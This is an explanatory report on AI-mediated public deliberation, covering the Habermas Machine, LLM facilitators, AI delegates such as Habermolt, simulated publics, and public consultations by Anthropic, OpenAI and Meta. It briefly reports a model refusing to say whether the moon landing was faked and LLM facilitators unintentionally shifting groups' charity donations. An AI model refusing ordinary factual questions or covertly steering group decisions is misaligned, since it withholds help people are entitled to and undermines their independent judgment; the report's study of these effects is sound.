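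Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement, and their groups became no less divided. Seeing other people's views was not enough to bring groups closer to agreement. But these people did not talk to one another, so the test doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. Groups also converged when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that having a shared statement may matter more than who wrote it.

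### What happened to minority views

The researchers used software to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the position under discussion. They estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the wording of the group statements. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements. After the critiques, their influence rose to 36%.

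Nevertheless, the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority gained them in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the text while losing supporters. The researchers found no sign that people changed their views because they had seen more statements leaning towards the majority, but this does not explain the shift.

People in a minority may also not feel heard when an AI conveys their views. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three senior members and one junior who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI paraphrased the junior's private objections and posted them to the group. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors dismissed the messages because they came from a machine, so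 the juniors felt ignored. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI posted its own counterarguments, which made them feel less alone in disagreeing. The experiment had only 24 groups, but it suggests that speaking through a machine can reduce a minority's authority.

### A representative sample of 200

Most of the 2024 study's participants came from an online recruitment site. For a final test, the developers and the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who reflected the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions.

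Group agreement rose much as it had in the earlier experiments. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
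| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for prisons and asylum, and opinion on Brexit did not change. A bias in the LLM could in principle have moved all the groups together. The researchers found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction its members moved, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

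The developers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that normally come before the discussion. In the Japanese Deliberative Poll on pensions, people changed their minds after learning about the options and questioning experts. The British participants could draw only on what they already knew and what the machine passed on from a few others. The machine cannot check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs may endorse a mistaken statement.

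Palomo Hernández noted in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that only the design team had used the machine, in controlled experiments. No government had therefore needed to decide whether to act on one of its statements.

### Live facilitators since 2024

LLMs have since become fast enough to join live conversations, and much of the later research tests them as facilitators. A facilitator asks questions, sums up or encourages quiet members while people talk directly to one another. The results have been mixed.

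Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities. The researchers, who also work at Google DeepMind, gave away $7,200 according to the results. In each round, participants each proposed a split between three charities, chatted for up to five minutes, and then proposed again. The researchers scored the similarity of the three proposals from 0 to 100.

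In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an LLM that mainly summarised, and one with an LLM that looked for problems such as hasty agreement. Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, but both changed how groups divided the budget. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summariser. In the smaller study, groups with a Gemini facilitator gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator did.

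The chat records suggest that this happened because facilitators repeated the splits people had proposed, which made an unusual suggestion look like a natural starting point. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they checked nine charities, so some differences could have arisen by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop for the Global Fund for Women, since it would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Nobody had instructed the software to favour or oppose any charity.

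Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they thought it included everyone. But in the records, turns were shared about as unequally as before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. In the smaller study, Gemini wrote more than four times as many words as the three people combined. This is a reason for caution about any deliberation project that treats participants' satisfaction as evidence of fairness.

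*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 138 groups of three people had to choose among three job candidates, and the correct choice was the one with the most "exceptional" qualities. All members saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two that the others could not see. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what its members knew.

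Whenever someone posted a message, an LLM scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another option. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the software wrote the corresponding message. It did not have the facts about the candidates or the right answer. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member received private ones. In both versions, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator.

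Pooling information probably explains part of the gain. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators did not reveal significantly more than unassisted groups, yet they did as well as groups with a shared facilitator.

### How the tasks and measures differ

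| Study | What the group had to do | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, 2024 | Endorse a statement on a political question | Statements by amateur mediators | People preferred the AI statement 56% of the time |
| Parisi and colleagues | Divide money among charities | No facilitator | No significant change in consensus, some change in the split |
| Córdova and colleagues | Find the best job candidate | No facilitator | 56.5% correct with AI, 32.6% without |

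The charity groups had little room to improve. After the first discussion, the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus. The rules also encouraged agreement by giving groups with more consensus more influence over the final donations. The unassisted hiring groups failed about two-thirds of the time, so a facilitator had much more room to help.

The hiring task also had missing information that a well-timed question could bring out. People dividing money among charities may have disagreements about what matters that no hidden fact will settle. Political questions often involve both missing information and disagreements about what matters. Residents discussing a new bus route may each know something useful about local traffic, which a facilitator could help them share. They may still disagree about whether to raise taxes to pay for the route.

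The hiring study counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. Facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading a last dissenter to join two people who were already right. In a political discussion, where no one can check the answer, the same pressure to agree could lead someone to drop a reasonable objection.

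An earlier study that Córdova and colleagues cite found that LLM facilitation increased information sharing without reliably improving accuracy, so the hiring result needs replicating. None of the three studies in the table compared AI with professional mediators or facilitators.

Researchers are also working on AI facilitators that interfere less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM that wrote its own facilitation rules after analysing 432 recorded conversations, then revised them over many rounds of feedback. It then guided 154 new groups through an open discussion, a negotiation and a choice of charity. These groups reported less friction and more comfort in speaking than earlier groups whose AI facilitators followed instructions written by experts. The new facilitator also used 29% fewer words. Every group had an AI facilitator, so the study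 cannot show whether people would have done better without one.

### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

The main philosophical objection to the Habermas Machine is that it manufactures agreement. In Habermas's theory, people deliberate by giving one another reasons, questioning them and answering objections. An agreement has authority because it has survived this process, and anyone may reopen it later. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine replaces this exchange with a prediction of what people will accept. Participants write and judge alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. If they change their minds, they do so in response to software rather than one another.

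In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this reading, people must be open to agreement for a real discussion to take place, but they may finish it without agreeing.

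Habermas took a similar view of the project. He had not approved the use of his name, according to the European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025). The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that he told a German newspaper in April 2025 that the name was apparently being used for publicity and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project or service. Habermas died the following year. Simanaitis (2026), in *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*, quotes a New Yorker essay by Alex Ross that describes him as "horrified" by the scheme.

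In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, objects that much of the valuable work of democracy happens through friction between people. The 2024 study measured whether people endorsed a text, but not whether they came to respect or trust those who disagreed with them. They may have found wording that everyone could accept while the underlying conflict stayed the same.

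The developers, Tessler and colleagues, reply most fully in their 2026 paper. They say the machine looks for "common ground", meaning statements that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for further talks. The developers describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, change or reject, and say that it should not make binding policy by itself. They concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, though people may speak more honestly when nobody is judging them. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

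This reply answers part of the criticism. The predictions only select a short list that people then vote on, so the final endorsement is not a prediction. Participants also give reasons in their opinions and critiques, and the critiques demonstrably change the text. Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine adds up preferences to maximise the group's total satisfaction applies better to an earlier version, since the 2024 system uses rankings.

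But the reply does not restore the exchange of reasons, because a participant who objects to an argument can send the objection only to the machine, which determines how much of it the others see. The voting rule also always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes every statement, so a group can tell that it has failed to agree only by checking the separate endorsement ratings. People converged after reading the machine's drafts but not after reading one another's opinions. The drafts may have explained the opposing views better, or people may tend to accept a reasonable-sounding compromise when offered one. An experiment comparing the machine with groups of people talking to one another would help to separate these explanations.

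Palomo Hernández also asks why Google would build such a tool, and suggests that publicising a socially useful form of AI could weaken demands for regulation. The article gives no direct evidence of this motive. The charity experiment raises a more practical concern, because ordinary summaries shifted real money without anyone intending it. If a public body used a company's model to mediate a discussion about regulating that company, even a small bias could matter, and participants would probably not notice it. Publishing the voting rule would let outsiders check how the software counted the rankings, but not whether the LLM had written fair statements or predicted people's preferences correctly.

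### From groups of five to thousands

The case for using AI mediation in mass participation assumes that it will work in groups much larger than the developers tested, which had at most five people. Newer LLMs can read a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine designed to win approval from so many people might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a statement reflected a thousand real opinions or included some that the LLM had invented.

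One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make mistakes easier to trace.

However, repeated majority votes can give a small group too much influence. In the worst case, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Assigning people to tables at random would make this very unlikely, and the machine's search for compromise should reduce the risk further. But the developers have not yet tested the scheme, and the risk would be higher if people sat with friends or neighbours.

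Larger groups would not make taking part any less work, either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's job, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI agents do this for them.

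## AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Some researchers propose giving each person an AI agent, built from that person's stated views, to take part in public discussions in their place. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and spending even half an hour on each would take a person 300 hours.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea of AI agents that deliberate for people to César Hidalgo, who proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. Elections make people choose between bundles of policies, partly because judging every policy separately would take too much effort. An agent that represented a voter's preferences could judge each policy, so the voter could support one party's tax plan and another's health plan.

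Gudiño-Rosero's team tested how well LLMs could predict people's policy choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained LLMs on data from half the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. All four were more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people. Newer models may do better than these old ones, but an AI delegate with 77% accuracy would misreport nearly one choice in four.

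Such errors matter less when the aim is to learn what a whole group wants, since a model can be wrong about many individuals and still improve an estimate for the group. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding an LLM's predictions for more volunteers raised this to about 75%.

### Delegates, simulated publics and rehearsals

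Researchers use similar software for three purposes that need different evidence.

| Use | Whom the agents stand for | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | A particular person, who can inspect and correct the agent | The agent contributes what that person would have contributed |
| Simulated public | A population, whose members may not know about it | Opinions, and changes of opinion, match those of real people |
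| Rehearsal | Nobody in particular | Organisers find faults in a plan or process before using it |

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that an AI delegate need not use the words of the person it represents, as long as the outcome is equally good for the participants. They trained LLMs to write the critiques that people contribute in a discussion with an AI mediator. When their best model replaced everyone's critiques, the predicted approval of the final statement hardly changed.

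When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique, the final statement stayed about equally close to the original whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. A delegate could therefore misstate an unusual view and still pass a test based on the final statement, because the mediator would have ignored that view anyway. The researchers intended their agents for simulation, not as substitutes for accountable people.

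The least ambitious use of these agents is rehearsal. *AGORA* (2026) simulates arguments about public transport plans to see how much the process affects the results, without trying to imitate real behaviour. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), an emergency planner said that simulations could improve procedures, but that the policy itself, protecting life and property, stayed the same.

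Simulating a community becomes riskier when officials treat the results as evidence of what that community wants or will do. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that a simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. The paper sets three conditions: officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings, the people simulated should help design and check the model, and identifiable people should be accountable for how it is used.

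### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, and 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each. The process works as follows, according to *Habermolt*:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps a "memory", a text about the user's views that it draws on in every deliberation.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it thinks it knows enough about the user to enter. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.
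3. The agent writes an opinion for the user. It can also read the other opinions and propose a statement for the whole group.
4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. If a new statement arrives later, the software puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next check in.
5. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. A weekly email shows them the recent action that an LLM considers most likely to misrepresent them.

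The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means two texts are equivalent, opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were no more distinctive when agents had longer memories or when users ran them on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models.

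The most likely explanation is that an LLM falls back on its standard answer when its memory contains little about the subject. The comparison is inconclusive because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who send an agent to a particular debate may already hold more distinctive views.

Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the record would be the same if they had never looked. A correction changes only the agent's memory and the opinion in question, so if the agent has made the same mistake in ten other deliberations, the user has to find and fix each one.

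In a test on ten deliberations, two LLM judges compared Habermolt's group statements with statements that a single LLM had written from the same opinions. Judging from each agent's point of view, they preferred Habermolt's in 62% and 93% of the clear-cut comparisons. But Habermolt's statements were vague. The judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements by an LLM told to be specific. No users took part, so the test shows that the statements suited the agents, but not necessarily the people they represent.

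### How people rate a delegate, and how delegates gain influence

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans each try three ways of helping to divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They rated having an agent speak for them about as fair as speaking for themselves, and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately.

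In all three versions, the other participants were AI agents, so the study did not compare delegation with a discussion among people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine choosing between the two.

The same team ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, and found that the agents did not have equal influence. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named exact figures or spoke later in the round. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those running on four other companies' models, and Mistral's had the least. Even if everyone had one agent, people who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it might still have more influence. Limits on how often agents speak might help, but Anthis and colleagues have not tested them. In the study with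 real participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

A delegate also gives its supplier a new kind of power. The supplier's software controls which debates the delegate joins, what it stores about its user and how it presents the user's case. Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition between LLM suppliers reduces this danger, because people can leave a supplier they distrust. But users have to notice a problem before they leave, and few of Habermolt's users appear to have checked for one.

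### South Korea's nuclear poll, repeated with agents

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel of 471 people answered surveys before receiving any information, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day session with experts and moderators. They recommended resuming construction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulated public would have responded the same way.

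The researchers built 498 agents for each of six LLMs, using the records of people who had answered the first survey. They chose the records so that the group matched the panel by age, sex and initial opinion. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer about the reactors. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in groups of six. In a separate run, each agent saw only its own earlier statements.

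The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
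| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's verdict. Only the Claude-Haiku-5.5 panel started close enough to the real panel for chance to explain the difference. After the information stage, support for resuming construction in the GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash panels was close to the real panel's, but only because it had fallen while the real panel's had risen.

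The real panel's percentages look steady because they exclude undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming grew from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the researchers let agents say they were undecided, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

In 21 comparisons between two groups of real respondents that clearly differed, such as supporters of different parties, the models correctly identified which group was more in favour 17 to 21 times. But their estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 percentage points on average.

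Debating each other also had little effect on the agents' changes of mind, since those working alone ended within nine points of those that had debated. The researchers then showed agents an argument against their position and varied only its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched sides when the argument appeared to be their own earlier statement, 75% when it had no source, and 18% when it came from another participant. Deliberation is supposed to work by people listening to each other, but these agents discounted an argument because another participant had made it.

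All six models could state the real panel's verdict when asked directly, so ignorance of the result does not explain the failure. But the test gave the models little to work with. Each person was described by only five facts, the models ran with reasoning turned off, and three short rounds replaced the panel's three days with experts. The results are strong evidence against using such agents to predict a public's verdict, but weaker evidence about a delegate that has interviewed its owner at length.

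Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a similar weakness across 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Groups of five AI agents began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found among human members. Discussion brought the humans' opinions closer together but moved the agents' opinions slightly apart. An automated measure of respect and reasoning still scored the agents' conversations almost as highly as human ones, so a transcript that seems thoughtful is weak evidence of deliberation. Flechtner concludes that LLMs should not act as citizens' digital representatives, and applies this criticism to Habermolt. However, the agents in the main experiment did not represent particular people.

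### Reach against learning and consent

The best argument for delegation is that most people otherwise take no part. An agent is always available and can enter far more debates than its owner has time for. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could handle technical subjects that people would need training to discuss, and could consider confidential information that a government or company cannot release. However, owners could not see the confidential information their agents had relied on.

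Enríquez and colleagues object that people have to deliberate themselves to get the benefits of deliberation. Participants learn about the issue, develop empathy for opponents and become more willing to accept a result they did not want. In their view, this civic learning is what makes an agreement valuable and binding, and an agreement reached without it lacks both qualities. They also warn that people who let an LLM form their opinions may become worse at forming their own.

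The experiment with 746 Americans gives this objection limited support. People who spoke for themselves changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for those whose agent spoke for them. Some of the change in both groups may be ordinary inconsistency, because no group simply answered the question twice. A changed answer also doesn't prove that someone understands the issue better, so the small gap is weak evidence that people learn nearly as much through a delegate.

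Defenders can point out that legislators already deliberate without their constituents, but voters can question legislators and remove them. Only its owner can hold an AI delegate to account, and doing so takes the attention that delegation is meant to save. Choosing a good delegate is hard even when the delegates are human. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments on liquid democracy, a system in which people can pass their votes to someone they trust. Delegation did worse than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain, and participants struggled to judge who would represent them well.

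### What an accurate delegate would settle

A perfectly accurate delegate would remove the fear of misrepresentation. Officials could learn what millions of people, including minorities whose views a summary might drop, think about subjects nobody has polled them on. Perfect accuracy would not make the delegates equally persuasive or settle which of a person's opinions a delegate should report.

In Japan's Deliberative Poll on pensions, AI delegates that followed their owners' existing views would have reported the initial 69% support for private accounts. Delegates that correctly predicted the effect of discussion would have reported 29%, but most of their owners would still have wanted private accounts. The government would then be rejecting a policy that most people supported, because of arguments those people had never heard. Predicting that people would consent after a discussion is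 also not the same as obtaining their consent, just as correctly guessing that someone would sign a contract does not bind them to it.

Organisers would also need a way to check the predictions. They could hold real discussions with a random sample of the people represented and compare the results. But this would be a mini-public, and its members' own conclusions would be better evidence than the delegates' forecasts.

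## AI companies that asked the public: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Three technology companies have asked members of the public how their AI products should behave. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 1,000 Americans write and vote on rules for a chatbot. OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways of consulting the public, and later compared about 1,000 people's preferences with its own rulebook. Meta has held online discussions in dozens of countries. A company can act on the advice by changing its own model, without waiting for a law, but it can also ignore the advice.

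### A constitution written by public vote

Anthropic trains its models partly by a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices steer it towards similar answers. Whoever writes the principles can therefore influence what millions of users read. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers set its models' values "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

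Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works for more public influence over AI. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, according to the full paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They left out people with no knowledge of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

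Participants used Polis, the program used in Taiwan's Uber consultation. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, and they submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

The researchers ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement could reach that score only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed.

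*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because the larger group could not impose a principle that the smaller one rejected. But people with unusual views inside either group could still lose every vote.

Finally, the researchers turned the statements into instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Few people would disagree with a statement like this, which may help explain why agreement exceeded disagreement by 75 percentage points on the typical statement.

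### How the public's model behaved

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. Its principles tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters also rated the two about equally. The largest difference in ratings was on harmlessness, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons.

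The public's model was more likely to answer some controversial questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused. But the public's model declined more often to give political opinions, so its answers were slightly further from those of every American political group.

The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution. Their experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model's behaviour in plausible ways, but it does not show that the model did everything the public had asked. Participants also never decided what should happen when two principles conflict, so this was left to the model.

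Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. According to its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. Organisers would also find it harder to assemble connected explanations than a list of principles from sentences that people had voted on separately.

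### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of employees and outside experts chose the winners.

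One team had encouraging results with a process called Collective Dialogues, which it used to write guidelines for AI assistants, including on the divisive subject of vaccines. Every guideline its American participants produced had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But each session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote left them with a result they strongly opposed.

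Other findings suggest that a single consultation is a weak basis for permanent rules. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more supportive of how models behaved. A team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing discussions because speech-recognition software worked poorly in major local languages.

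In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

### Testing the Model Spec against public preferences

The team's main published study concerns the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process:

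1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.
2. Each person reviewed between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
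4. Researchers and automated systems examined the disagreements and proposed changes to the document.
5. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt.

People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI had not asked them to read the rules in its Model Spec, so this figure does not show how many of the rules they endorsed. The company also notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how well the written rules match public opinion.

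Most disagreements concerned the limits of acceptable speech, such as political or sexual content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces several of the outcomes:

| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted a clarification that the model may write it about any topic, including a particular politician or party, if it does not exploit people's individual characteristics to manipulate them |
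| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, although OpenAI agreed in principle, because it wanted more research and safeguards |

The way OpenAI asked the question makes the refusal easier to defend. A participant might see nothing wrong with one tailored message, but a campaign could use the same feature to send millions. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case without considering such wider effects. They also had no discussion in which someone else might have pointed out these effects.

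In January 2026, OpenAI published more of what participants had said in the form of *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and objected to answers that implied poorer people were lazy.

Outsiders can use these criteria to score any company's model. When 982 people compared new answers, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when a participant added a criterion, only that person rated it, and the shortened version of the data often reflects dominant views. The researchers state that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, so publishing them did not commit the company to following them.

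### Meta's Community Forums

Meta gives participants more time to discuss the questions. Since late 2022, it has worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford to hold Deliberative Polls. The table draws on the current list on Meta's *Community Forums* page and an older version of that page.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading climate content (pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
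| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual worlds | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | Personalised AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with other companies | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, United States | 550 |

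The 2023 forum has the most detailed results, which *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) sets out country by country. A polling firm interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, and about 9% of them took part in the weekend event. Participants considered 38 proposals, including three on whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations to improve its service. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after the discussions.

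| A chatbot should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user does not know | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| If the user knows | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| If the user knows and can see and delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |

Participants turned against the secret use of past conversations and ended up most in favour of the version that gave users the most control. Meta's summary, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), reported that discussion had increased support for using past conversations if people knew about it. Support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. The summary did not mention the more popular proposal to let people delete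 their history.

Some of the answers also left Meta considerable freedom, because a product team could cite them in support of different designs. In Germany, 58.4% wanted chatbots to personalise responses using people's online activity, with permission, but 57.0% wanted chatbots to prioritise standard responses that did not rely on personal data. At least 15% must have supported both.

Meta says the forum influenced what its chatbots remember, how they notify users about data, and why its AI agents have a more neutral default style. It also says the 2022 forum on bullying played "a direct role" in adding a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds and can help mute it. These features fit what participants discussed, but the evidence that the forums led to them is Meta's own account. The company has not published what its teams had planned beforehand.

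Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the November 2025 forum on AI agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these if users had to approve the final action. Stanford planned a second forum with more companies for 2026. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, describes the findings but names no product decision that followed.

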